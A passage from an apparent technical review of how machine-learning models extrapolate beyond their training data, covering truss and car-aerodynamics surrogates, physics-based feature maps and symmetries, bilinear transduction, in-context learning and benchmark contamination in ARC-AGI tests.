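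After seven rounds of message passing, a joint has received no information about a support eight bars away, although in a real truss that support affects how far the joint moves.

After retraining on just 200 designs from the missing family, the network's error was on average 5.5% lower than that of the network trained on all five families. Pretraining on trusses even helped with towers under sideways loads, where a pretrained network retrained on 20 towers did better than a new network trained on 500. Before retraining, however, the pretrained network was about as far off on a new family as an untrained one, so pretraining was useful mainly as a starting point for further training.

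### Shortest paths in larger graphs

Some graph networks predict well on graphs much larger than any in their training data. Xu and colleagues explain this with their finding that ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions from sufficiently varied data but fail on most nonlinear ones. A graph network is built from small ReLU networks, so it should extend to new graphs if each small network only has to learn a linear step and the architecture supplies the nonlinear steps.

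Their main example is finding the shortest distance from a starting point to every node of a road map. The Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeating one step:

$$d_k(u)=\min_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big]$$

Suppose direct roads lead from the start to A (2 km) and to B (5 km), and a 1 km road connects A and B. The first step gives distances of 2 km for A and 5 km for B. The second step compares the direct road to B with the route through A, which is 2 + 1 = 3 km long, and lowers B's distance to 3 km.

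The shortest distance to a node in a graph can be found by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge and taking the minimum. If a graph network has this minimum built in, the small networks inside it only have to learn the addition. Addition is linear, so they can still work for distances longer than any in training. If the graph network sums over neighbours instead, the small networks have to imitate the minimum themselves, which works only within the training range. In the experiments, the choice mattered less on graphs like those in training, but on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths, only the network with the built-in minimum predicted well.

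The training graphs must also be varied. A network might be trained to find the largest number of edges at any node. If all the training graphs are rings, every node has two edges, so the largest number, the smallest and the average are all 2, and the data don't show which one the network should return. Xu and colleagues found larger errors after training on rings or ladders, even when the network had a built-in maximum operation. For shortest paths, errors were largest after training on very sparse or very dense graphs.

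The nonlinear step can also go into the inputs. In another experiment, graph networks predicted the velocities of bodies that attract each other by gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, they extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. The researchers then gave each edge the quantity

$$m_v\,\frac{x_v-x_u}{\lVert x_v-x_u\rVert^3}$$

where $m_v$ is the mass of the other body and $x$ stands for position. This adds no information, since the networks already had the masses and positions, but it leaves only linear steps to learn, and extrapolation improved.

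In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved an error guarantee for the shortest-path case. Their network has a built-in minimum operation, and its training loss is the average error plus a penalty for each nonzero weight. The training set needs only a few small graphs, most of them simple chains. If the loss is within a sufficiently small $\epsilon$ of its lowest possible value, each prediction on a graph of any size differs from the result of $K$ Bellman-Ford steps by at most $M\epsilon$ times that result, where $M$ is the number of nodes that count towards the training loss. With 50 such nodes and an $\epsilon$ of 0.0002, the error is at most 1%.

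The proof works by counting nonzero weights. To predict the training graphs accurately, a network needs at least as many as the algorithm requires, and each additional one adds a penalty to the loss. A network with nearly the lowest possible loss must therefore carry out the algorithm almost exactly.

This result is consistent with the earlier argument that data from a limited range cannot determine what happens outside it, because it also relies on two assumptions, the built-in minimum and the preference for few weights. Both happen to be correct for shortest paths. The guarantee covers only $K$ steps. A large graph can have shortest paths with more than $K$ edges, and finding them requires running the network repeatedly, which lets errors accumulate.

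The truss network did not match its task in this way. Whalen and Mueller chose its message-passing rule partly because the rule works for any arrangement of bars, but each joint's displacement depends on how forces balance across the whole truss.

### How networks read a car's surface

Networks take car bodies as input in the form of points or grids, because car bodies have no joints and bars. PointNet applies one small network to every sampled point and takes the maximum of the results over all points. RegDGCNN links each point to its nearest neighbours and passes messages along the links. A Fourier neural operator needs a regular grid, so one version first maps the car onto 32 × 32 × 32 cells. Transolver, a type of transformer, sorts the points into groups and exchanges information among all the groups, so the shape of the front can influence the prediction at the rear.

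Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *CarBench*, compared eleven models, including these four, on DrivAerNet++, a collection of about 8,000 simulated cars. The models predict the air pressure at points on the surface. The main measure is the relative L2 error,

$$e=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat p_i-p_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

where $p_i$ is the simulated pressure at point $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the prediction. If the true pressures at two points are 3 and 4 and a model predicts 3 for both, the error is 1/5, or 0.2. A model that predicts zero everywhere has an error of 1. On 1,154 held-out cars, the errors were 0.38 for PointNet, 0.30 for the Fourier neural operator, 0.20 for RegDGCNN and 0.15 for Transolver.

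Even the number of points is better kept the same as in training. The models trained on 10,000 points per car, while the full simulation has about 455,000. To cover the full surface, Elrefaie and colleagues ran most of the models on successive sets of 10,000 points, which raised the errors by at most 0.005.

### Training on some body styles and testing on others

Cars come in three basic rear shapes. A fastback's roof slopes down to the tail in one line, a notchback has a separate boot, and an estateback has a long roof with a steep rear end. Elrefaie and colleagues trained Transolver and a variant, Transolver++, on one or two of these shapes and tested both models on the rest.

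| Trained on | Training cars | Tested on | Transolver | Transolver++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estatebacks and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estatebacks | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Fastbacks | 4,265 | Estatebacks and notchbacks | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Estatebacks | 1,108 | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Notchbacks | 1,122 | Estatebacks and fastbacks | 0.43 | 0.45 |
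| Estatebacks and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 0.49 | 0.50 |

All the simulations use the same method and air speed and differ only in shape, so the experiment tests only the range condition. A network trained on estatebacks and fastbacks predicts notchbacks almost as well as Transolver predicts styles in its training data. When the training data has no fastbacks, the errors are about three times as large as on styles it includes.

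Fastbacks are also by far the most common style in the collection, so every training set that includes them is large. Elrefaie and colleagues therefore do not claim to separate the effect of more cars from that of more varied shapes. Separating the two would require training sets of equal size.

The number of cars is probably not the whole explanation, though. Transolver trained only on estatebacks had an average error of 0.398 on 5,332 fastbacks and 1,403 notchbacks. When trained on notchbacks as well, it had twice as much data, but its error on the same fastbacks was 0.489. If the reported errors are averages over cars, the first network must have done better on fastbacks than the second, unless its error on notchbacks was below about 0.05, a third of Transolver's error on familiar styles. The benchmark reports no repeated training runs for these splits, so the difference may be partly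 due to chance.

### Transfer to other simulations

In practice, the simulations often change along with the shapes. Nerrise and colleagues took five surrogates trained on 436 variants of a single notchback from the DrivAerML dataset and tested them on four other datasets: DrivAerNet++, SHIFT-SUV (quarter-scale sport utility vehicles), and AhmedML and WindsorML (two kinds of simplified test body).

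DrivAerML simulates the large eddies around the car as they change, then averages over time. DrivAerNet++ uses a steady method that takes less computation and represents all turbulence with an approximate model. The air moves at 38.9 metres per second in DrivAerML and 30 metres per second in DrivAerNet++.

The table gives relative L2 errors for pressure. "Zero-shot" means the surrogate was not trained on DrivAerNet++. Fine-tuning trains the existing surrogate further on ten simulations from DrivAerNet++, while training from scratch uses the same ten simulations but starts from random weights.

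| Surrogate | DrivAerML | DrivAerNet++, zero-shot | DrivAerNet++, from scratch | DrivAerNet++, fine-tuned | DrivAerML after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTransolver | 0.04 | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Transolver | 0.04 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| DoMINO | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| GINO | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.28 | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

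Every surrogate could take the new cars as input, but none predicted their pressures accurately. Predicting each car's own average pressure at every point would give an error of 0.77, which is lower than any of the zero-shot errors. GeoTransolver was the most accurate surrogate on DrivAerML but the least accurate on DrivAerNet++. Across all four new datasets, 16 of the 20 zero-shot errors were higher than those from predicting the average pressure everywhere. Networks trained on only ten of the new simulations were far more accurate.

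### What fine-tuning adds

Pretraining on DrivAerML seems to have contributed little, judging by the last columns of the table. Nerrise and colleagues made 40 comparisons between fine-tuning and training from scratch across all four datasets, covering pressure and air friction on the surface. Fine-tuning had the lower error in only 17. On WindsorML, fine-tuning GeoTransolver gave a pressure error 41% higher than training it from scratch.

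The benefit of fine-tuning depends on how much new data there is. For a sixth surrogate, AB-UPT, fine-tuning on one AhmedML simulation gave an error of 0.65, compared with 0.88 for training from scratch. With 20 simulations, fine-tuning gave a higher error than training from scratch, 0.11 compared with 0.05. With 150 simulations, the errors were equal.

Retraining helped far more consistently with the trusses, perhaps partly because all the truss simulations used the same kind of calculation. The studies' training settings may also explain some of the difference. Nerrise and colleagues let the networks trained from scratch learn in larger steps, because the small steps suited to fine-tuning would have made those networks look worse. Whalen and Mueller used the same settings for retrained networks and those trained from scratch.

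Fine-tuning also made the surrogates less accurate on the cars they were first trained on. Transolver's error on those cars, from DrivAerML, rose from 0.04 to 0.35. Nerrise and colleagues reduced this loss with GeoReplay, a method that mixes in old simulations of similar shapes and uses their updates only where they agree with the updates from the new data. With GeoReplay, Transolver's error on DrivAerML rose only to 0.10, and its error on the new cars, from DrivAerNet++, stayed at 0.20.

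Training on several datasets did not make networks accurate on unseen ones either. Transolver and GeoTransolver, trained on all five datasets together, were 12–13% more accurate on DrivAerML than the same networks trained on DrivAerML alone, and about as accurate as single-dataset networks on the other four. But when they were trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, their errors were 6 to 20 times those of a network trained on the fifth.

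### A bound with separate terms for shape and physics

The bound by Nerrise and colleagues mentioned earlier separates two causes of such failures. For a fixed surrogate, let $m_S(g)$ be its expected error on a car of shape $g$ in the source simulations, and $m_T(g)$ its expected error on the same shape in the target simulations. The bound rests on two assumptions:

$$|m_T(g)-m_T(g')|\le L\,d(g,g'),\qquad |m_T(g)-m_S(g)|\le\delta_{\text{phys}}$$

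Under the first, the error in the target simulations changes by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between two shapes. Under the second, switching from source to target simulations changes the error on any source shape by at most $\delta_{\text{phys}}$. The average errors $R_T$ and $R_S$ then satisfy

$$|R_T-R_S|\le L\,\mathcal T+\delta_{\text{phys}}$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the average distance between target and source shapes when they are matched as closely as possible.

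The proof pairs each target car with a source car. Replacing the target car's shape with the source car's, while keeping the target simulation, changes the average error by at most $L\,\mathcal T$. Replacing the target simulation with the source simulation then changes it by at most $\delta_{\text{phys}}$. For example, with a source error of 0.04, an $L$ of 5, an average distance $\mathcal T$ of 0.02 and a $\delta_{\text{phys}}$ of 0.6, the target error is at most 0.74.

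The first term corresponds to the range condition, since it shrinks as the source shapes cover the target shapes more closely. The second is a form of concept shift, because the same shape has different correct answers in the source and target data. A difference in speed is enough to cause this, since pressure grows roughly with the square of speed. A given car has about 41% less pressure at 30 metres per second than at 38.9. A surrogate that receives only the shape and predicts the pressures at the higher speed perfectly would overestimate those at the lower speed by 68%, a relative error of 0.68. Nerrise and colleagues do not report converting the pressures in DrivAerNet++, so the difference in speed may explain part of the error on that dataset.

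To measure the distance between two shapes, they scaled each body to a length of 1, sampled 1,024 points from its surface and averaged the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other body. The typical distance to the closest DrivAerML training car was 0.018 for held-out DrivAerML cars, 0.020 for DrivAerNet++ cars, 0.022 for the SUVs and about 0.035 for the simplified bodies.

Much of this distance probably comes from the sampling. Two random samples of 1,024 points from the same box, with the proportions of a car (1 × 0.4 × 0.3), would be about 0.02 apart. Small differences in shape between road cars therefore barely change the distance, even if they change where the air separates from the rear window.

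The measured distances also do not explain the results. All five surrogates had lower zero-shot errors on the SUVs than on DrivAerNet++, even though the SUVs were slightly further from the training cars. It may have helped that the SUV simulations follow changing eddies, as those in DrivAerML do. With drag included, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 5 of 15 comparisons on the SUVs, no more often than on AhmedML, which was much further from the training cars.

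An engineer can compute the distances before running any new simulation, but not $L$ or the physics term $\delta_{\text{phys}}$. Simulating a few of the original training cars with the new method and speed would give a direct estimate of $\delta_{\text{phys}}$, because the shapes would be the same and only the simulation would differ.

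## Building known laws and symmetries into a model

A known scaling law could close part of the gap between the car datasets without new simulations. Air pressure around a car grows roughly with the square of speed, so an engineer can divide every pressure by the square of the air speed before training, then multiply the predictions by the square of the new speed. A surrogate trained at 38.9 metres per second can then give sensible pressures at 30. The scaling brings the new case within the training range, provided that the law also holds for that case.

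### Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to orbit its star to its distance from the star:

$$T=a^{3/2}M^{-1/2},\qquad \log T=1.5\log a-0.5\log M$$

Here $T$ is the period in years, $M$ is the star's mass in units of the Sun's, and $a$ is the distance in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. Around a star like the Sun, a planet at 0.25 AU takes 46 days to complete an orbit, and a planet at 4 AU takes 8 years. Taking logarithms makes this relation linear.

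Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets from NASA's Exoplanet Archive with orbits under 0.5 AU, then tested the models on 481 planets further out, up to 20 AU.

| Inputs | Model | Error under 0.5 AU | Error beyond 0.5 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Distance and mass | Linear regression | 26.0% | 63.1% |
| Logarithms of both | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
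| Logarithms of both | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Logarithm of distance only | Linear regression | 16.4% | 21.2% |

Both the inputs and the model had to fit the law. Linear regression failed on the raw inputs, and the network failed on the logarithms, although under 0.5 AU the network did almost as well as linear regression.

Periodic inputs brought the sine's test points into the training range, but logarithms left the distant planets far outside it, since the base-10 logarithm of 0.5 is −0.3 and that of 20 is 1.3. The logarithms only made the relation linear, which helps if the model continues straight lines. The researchers' sine network used tanh units, which level off. If their Kepler network did too, this would explain its failure, and a ReLU network might have done better.

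The regression gave exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, very close to the true 1.5 and −0.5. This was easier than it looks because astronomers often measure a planet's period and use Kepler's law to calculate its distance from its star, so some of the distances in the archive already assume the law.

A simulated chemical reaction gave a similar result. The concentration $x_i$ of each of two substances changes at the rate $F-Bx_i-Rx_ix_j$, where the terms represent inflow, outflow and the reaction between the two substances. The models were trained on concentrations from 0.4 to 1.2 and tested on concentrations from 0 to 2. A network given only the raw concentrations had an error of 24.4%. Adding the product $x_ix_j$ as an input reduced this to 16.9%, while linear regression with the same inputs had an error of 0.0%.

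A partly correct feature map can be worse than none. For the planets, linear regression with the logarithm of distance and raw mass had an error of 14.1%. With raw distance and the logarithm of mass, the error was far above 9,999%, probably because the predicted period grew exponentially with distance.

In the earlier task with four interacting inputs, applying the correct periodic transformation to one, two or three inputs gave the network a higher error (0.503 to 0.599) than transforming none (0.353). Transforming all four reduced the error to 0.009. However, a constant prediction would have had an error of about 0.246, so the network did worse than a constant even with no inputs transformed.

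### Dimensionless numbers

Engineers have long used a special kind of feature map to predict full-size behaviour from small-scale tests. The pressure lost in a smooth pipe depends on the fluid's speed $v$, density $\rho$ and viscosity $\mu$, and on the pipe's diameter $D$. Since the physics cannot depend on whether someone measures in metres or feet, the relation must also hold between quantities without units. For a pressure loss of $\Delta p$ over a length $L$, two such quantities are enough, the Reynolds number and the friction factor:

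$$\text{Re}=\frac{\rho vD}{\mu},\qquad f=\frac{\Delta p}{L}\cdot\frac{D}{\tfrac12\rho v^2}$$

The friction factor depends only on the Reynolds number. Suppose a laboratory pumps water through a 5-centimetre pipe at 0.5 to 3 metres per second, which gives Reynolds numbers from 25,000 to 150,000. A planned oil pipeline is 1 metre wide, and the oil is 18 times as viscous as water and 10% less dense. The pipeline's diameter and the oil's viscosity are far outside the range of the tests, but at 2 metres per second the Reynolds number is 100,000, which is well within the tested range.

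Water flowing through the small pipe at 2 metres per second has the same Reynolds number as the flow in the pipeline. If the water loses 720 pascals of pressure per metre, the friction factor $f$ is 0.018, and the pipeline should lose about 32 pascals per metre. The map also reduces the need for data. Testing every combination of ten values of each of four inputs would take 10,000 tests, while testing ten values of the Reynolds number takes ten.

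This fails if the list of quantities is incomplete, for example if it omits the roughness of the pipe wall. Steel pipes have a roughness of about 0.05 millimetres, which is a thousandth of the small pipe's diameter but only a twenty-thousandth of the pipeline's. Standard formulas then give a friction factor of about 0.022 for the small pipe and 0.018 for the pipeline, so a test on a small pipe made of the same steel would overestimate the pipeline's loss by about a fifth.

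Sometimes a scale-model test cannot match every relevant dimensionless number. A 4-metre model of a 100-metre ship that travels at 10 metres per second must move at 2 metres per second to produce waves of the right shape. At that speed in the same water, its Reynolds number is 125 times too low, so engineers have to estimate the friction separately.

### Inputs for a warmer climate

Removing units from a model's inputs does not guarantee that new cases fall within the training range. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) looked for inputs, with or without units, whose distribution stays nearly the same as the climate warms.

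Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells around 100 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. A network trained on finer simulations can estimate how the clouds heat and moisten each column of air, but it must also work in climates warmer than those in its training data.

One of the usual inputs is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Near sea level, a kilogram of air can hold about 14.5 grams at 20 °C and 23.5 grams at 28 °C. At 80% of its maximum, the warmer air contains 18.8 grams, more than the cooler air can hold. Air at 80% of its maximum has a relative humidity of 80% at either temperature, so the researchers used relative humidity instead. They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of air rising from near the surface. They also divided the heat that evaporation carries upwards by a measure of how far the air near the surface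 is from saturation.

The table gives mean squared errors for models trained on a simulated ocean planet 4 degrees colder than today's climate.

| Model | Same climate | 8 degrees warmer | Same temperature, with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, new inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, new inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

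The new inputs cut the network's error in the warmer climate by a factor of five. A network trained directly on that climate with raw inputs had an error of 362, so little room for improvement remained. The new inputs also helped the network a lot on the planet with continents, but linear regression was still better. The adjustment for evaporation works less well over land.

The researchers trained networks on the cold climate and ranked possible inputs by how well the networks did in today's climate. Their choice of inputs therefore used results from outside the training climate. They did not use the further 4 degrees of warming to make that choice, so it was a genuine test.

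In *CERA*, Liu and O'Gorman (2025) let a network find suitable inputs. The network converts the temperature and humidity at each height into three new numbers. During training, a penalty pushes two of them towards the same distribution in the present climate and in one 4 degrees warmer. The model predicts from those two alone. Training requires inputs from the warmer climate but no outputs from it. In the warmer climate, the average R² was 0.26 with raw inputs, 0.46 with relative humidity and buoyancy, and 0.53 with the learned inputs.

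The hand-made inputs gave more consistent results across training runs. The learned numbers may also relate to the output differently in the two climates, even if their distributions match. In the example of the renovated houses, the two sides of the street had nearly identical distributions but opposite labels.

Running a network inside a climate model is a harder test, because the network's errors affect its later inputs. In *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation*, Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a global model's storm calculation with networks. Using relative humidity improved the results in a warmer climate. A network trained on the warmer climate did about equally well in both climates, perhaps because a warm planet still has cool regions.

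### Symmetries

A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the output the same or alters it in a known way. For example, a car and its mirror image have the same drag in still air. If an output depends only on the distance from a centre, a designer can give the network $r=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ instead of $x$ and $y$. The network's predictions are then the same at every angle, including angles missing from the training data.

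Rocha and colleagues tested this on the function $1/r^2$. Networks that received $r$ had an error of 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at new angles. At new distances their error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The symmetry makes the angle irrelevant, but the network still has to learn how the output changes with $r$, and it predicts this no better than an ordinary network at new distances.

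Imposing a false symmetry causes errors that training cannot remove. The monolithic building model, for example, ignores a building's orientation, which is reasonable for heat lost through the walls but wrong for heat gained from the sun.

Designers can build in conservation laws too. A Hamiltonian network learns a single function $H(q,p)$, the energy at position $q$ and momentum $p$, and the model derives the motion from it:

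$$\dot q=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \dot p=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot H=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\dot q+\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\dot p=0$$

The learned energy stays constant whatever function the network has learned, but the predicted path can still be wrong, as Rocha and colleagues point out. For a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness, the true energy is $p^2/2+q^2/2$. If the network learns $p^2/2+0.6q^2$ instead, the predicted motion is about 10% too fast and half a cycle out of step after about five cycles. The true energy of the predicted motion also rises and falls by 20%.

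### Physical equations in the training objective

Another approach is to penalise a network during training when it violates a known equation. Suppose an unheated room starts at 20 °C, the outside air is at 0 °C, and the room's temperature falls according to $\dot T=-kT$. A physics-informed network $h(t)$ minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(t_i)-T_i\big)^2+\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(\dot h(s_j)+k\,h(s_j)\big)^2$$

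The first term measures how well the network fits $N$ measured temperatures. The second measures how badly the network violates the equation at $M$ chosen times $s_j$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Checking the equation requires no measurements, so these times can extend far beyond the data. If they stop where the data stop, the penalty does not reduce the uncertainty in later temperatures.

The equation must also be right. Suppose equipment gives off enough heat to keep the room at 5 °C in the long run, so the true temperature is $5+15e^{-t/10}$ after $t$ hours. If $k$ is fitted to measurements from the first two hours, the equation without this heat source matches them to within 0.02 degrees. After 40 hours, it predicts 1.1 °C, but the room is at 5.3 °C. Aguilar and colleagues similarly say that physics-informed networks help when the assumed structure is correct and do worse otherwise.

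A true law can also constrain a model too little to improve its predictions much. Beucler and colleagues cite earlier work in which a climate neural network obeyed conservation laws almost exactly but still made large errors in a warmer climate. Conserving energy limits the total heating in a column of air but does not determine how much occurs at each height.

### Prediction from a known case and a familiar difference

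Bilinear transduction, the method of Netanyahu and colleagues, does not require anyone to know the law in advance. It predicts the output for a new case $x$ from a training case $x'$, called the anchor, and the difference between them:

$$h(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{p} f_k(x-x')\,g_k(x')$$

Two networks, trained on pairs of known cases, compute $f_k$ and $g_k$. For a new case, the method chooses an anchor whose difference from the new case resembles a difference between two training cases. To predict the demand of a building with a wall U-value of 0.10, it could use a building at 0.15 as the anchor. The difference of −0.05 also occurs between training buildings at 0.25 and 0.20, so only the combination of anchor and difference is new.

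The products make new combinations possible. Suppose a renovation cuts one building's demand from 60 to 48 MWh, a factor of 0.8. If the renovation has the same relative effect on every building, one that needs 40 MWh will need 32 MWh afterwards, even if no building in the data needs so little. Several products can represent more complicated relations.

The method can extrapolate only about one width of the training range beyond the data, because no two training cases differ by more than that. If the training U-values run from 0.15 to 0.25, it could make predictions down to 0.05. In tests it extended periodic functions accurately but did much worse on polynomials, even though they have a suitable form. A polynomial of degree $n$ can be written as a sum of $n+1$ such products.

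In one simulation, a robot was trained to push an object to targets on one side and tested on targets on the other. It missed by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.26 when it used an ordinary network. With an ordinary network that also received anchors and differences, it missed by 0.16, so the products accounted for much of the improvement. When the robot only had to reach for a target, linear regression did just as well.

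In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 12 properties of solids and four of molecules. For each property, they trained the model without the 5% of materials that had the highest values. In one case, the model predicted the stiffness of a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium from an anchor compound of bismuth, holmium and palladium. The difference between these two compounds resembled the difference between two training compounds that had neighbouring elements in place of uranium and holmium.

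The table compares bilinear transduction with the best of the other methods. Errors are in each property's own units or on a logarithmic scale. The last two columns show the share of each method's top picks that were correct in a test that mixed the top materials with ordinary ones.

| Property | Error, best other method | Error, bilinear | Correct picks, best other method | Correct picks, bilinear |
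|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compression (Materials Project data) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 22% | 60% |
| Band gap (AFLOW data) | 1.47 | 1.51 | 16% | 22% |
| Thermal conductivity | 0.97 | 0.83 | 15% | 9% |
| Energy released on dissolving in water | 0.42 | 0.08 | 50% | 83% |
| Binding to the enzyme BACE | 0.93 | 0.73 | 7% | 6% |

Bilinear transduction had the lowest error for 14 of the 16 properties, although some differences were tiny. Those errors cover only materials with extreme values, so they favour methods that exaggerate, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Training may add to this, because the researchers always used the material with the lower value as the anchor. The picks are a fairer test, and on them the method came first for 10 properties, tied for two and lost on four.

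These materials had extreme outputs but did not necessarily have unusual inputs. For example, the study did not test whether a model trained on metals can predict the properties of ceramics.

### The claim that a model must match the true mechanism

Rocha and colleagues propose that a model generalises outside its training data only if it is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that produced the data. That is, the model's parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism for every possible input. The formula $x^2$ is structurally equivalent to squaring, but a ReLU network fitted to $x^2$ is not, however small its error on the training data.

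To illustrate this, the researchers used 1,200 points of the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre. A program that searches through formulas found the exact one. Six neural networks together had an average error above 4 at distances of 2.2 to 4, although the function stays between −1 and 1. But the researchers had included the sine among the operations the program could use. Without it, the program returned a wrong formula, which they could recognise by its poor fit to the training data. With noisy data, the poor fit would be harder to notice.

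If "generalises" means exact agreement at any distance, the rule is close to a definition, because structural equivalence requires agreement on every input. Rocha and colleagues would consider the rule refuted only if a fitted model agreed exactly on a shift chosen to make the model fail. They accept that high accuracy on a particular shift would not be enough.

If it means useful accuracy, the rule is too strict. Newton's law of gravity is only an approximation to general relativity, but astronomers used it to predict where to find Neptune. The Kepler regression was also inexact, but the error of 0.007 in its distance exponent changes the predicted period by only 2.6% when the distance grows 40-fold. Whether a prediction is accurate enough for practical use depends mainly on how quickly the error grows with distance from the data.

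Rocha and colleagues also argue that scaling up a model enlarges only its fitted part. The structure the designer supplied, such as the distance $r$ or the equations that conserve energy, stays the same. Bilinear transduction depends less on the designer because it learns from the data how differences between cases affect the output, but someone must still describe the cases so that equal differences have related effects.

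## Whether very large training sets remove the conditions

Designers can build a law into a model only if they know the law. When they don't, a possible alternative is to train the model on a very large and varied dataset, because a new case may then resemble one in the training data. Researchers call models trained this way foundation models. Language models such as GPT and Claude are the best-known examples, and others exist for tables and time series.

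One view is that training on very large data sets only widens the range of cases a model can handle. On this view, the model still interpolates among patterns in its data and fails on cases unlike any of them, but fewer such cases remain. The other view is that enough varied data teach the model general procedures, such as carrying a digit in addition or testing a guess against an observation, which it can apply to problems with a new structure.

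Suppose a model has been trained only on sums of numbers with up to four digits. It should fail on ten-digit numbers if it has learned only what such sums typically look like, but succeed if it has learned to add digit by digit and carry, because each step resembles those in training even though the whole sum is outside the training range. Similarly, the component models had not been trained on an L-shaped building, but they had been trained on walls like the ones it had. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether models learn such steps when no designer has divided up the problem.

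### Learning from examples in the prompt

Foundation models can take on a new task without any change to their weights. A language model that receives "3 → 6, 10 → 20, 7 →" will usually continue with 14. Researchers call this in-context learning. Müller and colleagues explain it as an average over all the sources that could have produced the examples:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_{l}p(y\mid x,l)\;p(l\mid D)$$

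Here $D$ is the set of examples in the prompt, $x$ is the new input, and $l$ runs over the possible sources, such as "double the number". Pretraining determines which sources the model considers, and the examples determine how much weight each source gets. The range condition now applies both to the new input, which should resemble the examples in the prompt, and to the set of examples, which should resemble sets from pretraining.

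An average of several sources can produce a prediction that no single source would. Müller and colleagues trained a network on sine waves of one frequency and on straight lines. When they gave it points from a gently sloping wave, which neither source produces, it fitted both the slope and the wave. But after training on the waves alone, it predicted an almost flat line when given points from a wave of a different frequency.

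More examples in the prompt can't add a source that the model lacks. In another of their cases, the model's only candidates are two coins, which land heads 30% and 60% of the time, and the prompt shows tosses of a fair coin. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the 60% coin is about twice as likely as the other, and the weighted average gives heads a probability of 49.8%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the 60% coin is about 800 times as likely, and the prediction worsens to about 60%, although the true probability is 50%.

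Aguilar and colleagues tested two foundation models with fixed weights, TabPFN and TimesFM, on their sine task. TabPFN is a prior-fitted network for tables, and TimesFM forecasts time series. With $x$ itself as input, TabPFN had an error of 226.2% outside the window, compared with 155.9% for a network trained only on the sine. With the sine and cosine of $x$ as inputs, TabPFN's error was 0.1%. TimesFM had an error of 8.9% without periodic inputs and 1.0% with them.

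The result for TimesFM suggests that pretraining can replace a feature map, but the model also continued points from the polynomial $T_9$ as a wave. Its forecast was within 9.5% of the sine and off by 99.8% from the polynomial. Pretraining seems to have given TimesFM a bias toward repeating patterns, which is sensible for daily temperatures or weekly sales, but the data in the window could not show whether it was right here.

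Neither model did well on the power law $x^2$, even with logarithms of both $x$ and $y$. TabPFN was off by 85.4% and TimesFM by 28.3%, compared with 3.2% for linear regression. TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the outputs it had received, a maximum of about 4. Predicting 4 everywhere would give an error of about 90%. For single numerical predictions like these, pretraining changes the assumption about what lies beyond the data, but the new assumption can still be wrong.

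### Whether a test case is really new

Aguilar and colleagues knew exactly which points they had put in the prompt, but the pretraining data of commercial language models are mostly undisclosed. When such a model correctly answers an apparently new question, it may have worked out the answer, or its training data may have included something very similar.

Keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the problem for the foundation's earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The foundation keeps the official test puzzles private, but a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones. The private puzzles would then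 be new to the model but closely resemble puzzles in its training data.

The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers, with no mention of the test or of colours in the prompt. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the test's colour code. This is good evidence that the training data included material from the test, though not that it included the private puzzles.

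A model can have some success on these puzzles without very broad pretraining. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles.

### Small language models trained from scratch

Researchers who train a model themselves know what it has seen. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. In each problem, the model has to apply two operations in a row, and it writes out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before the answer.

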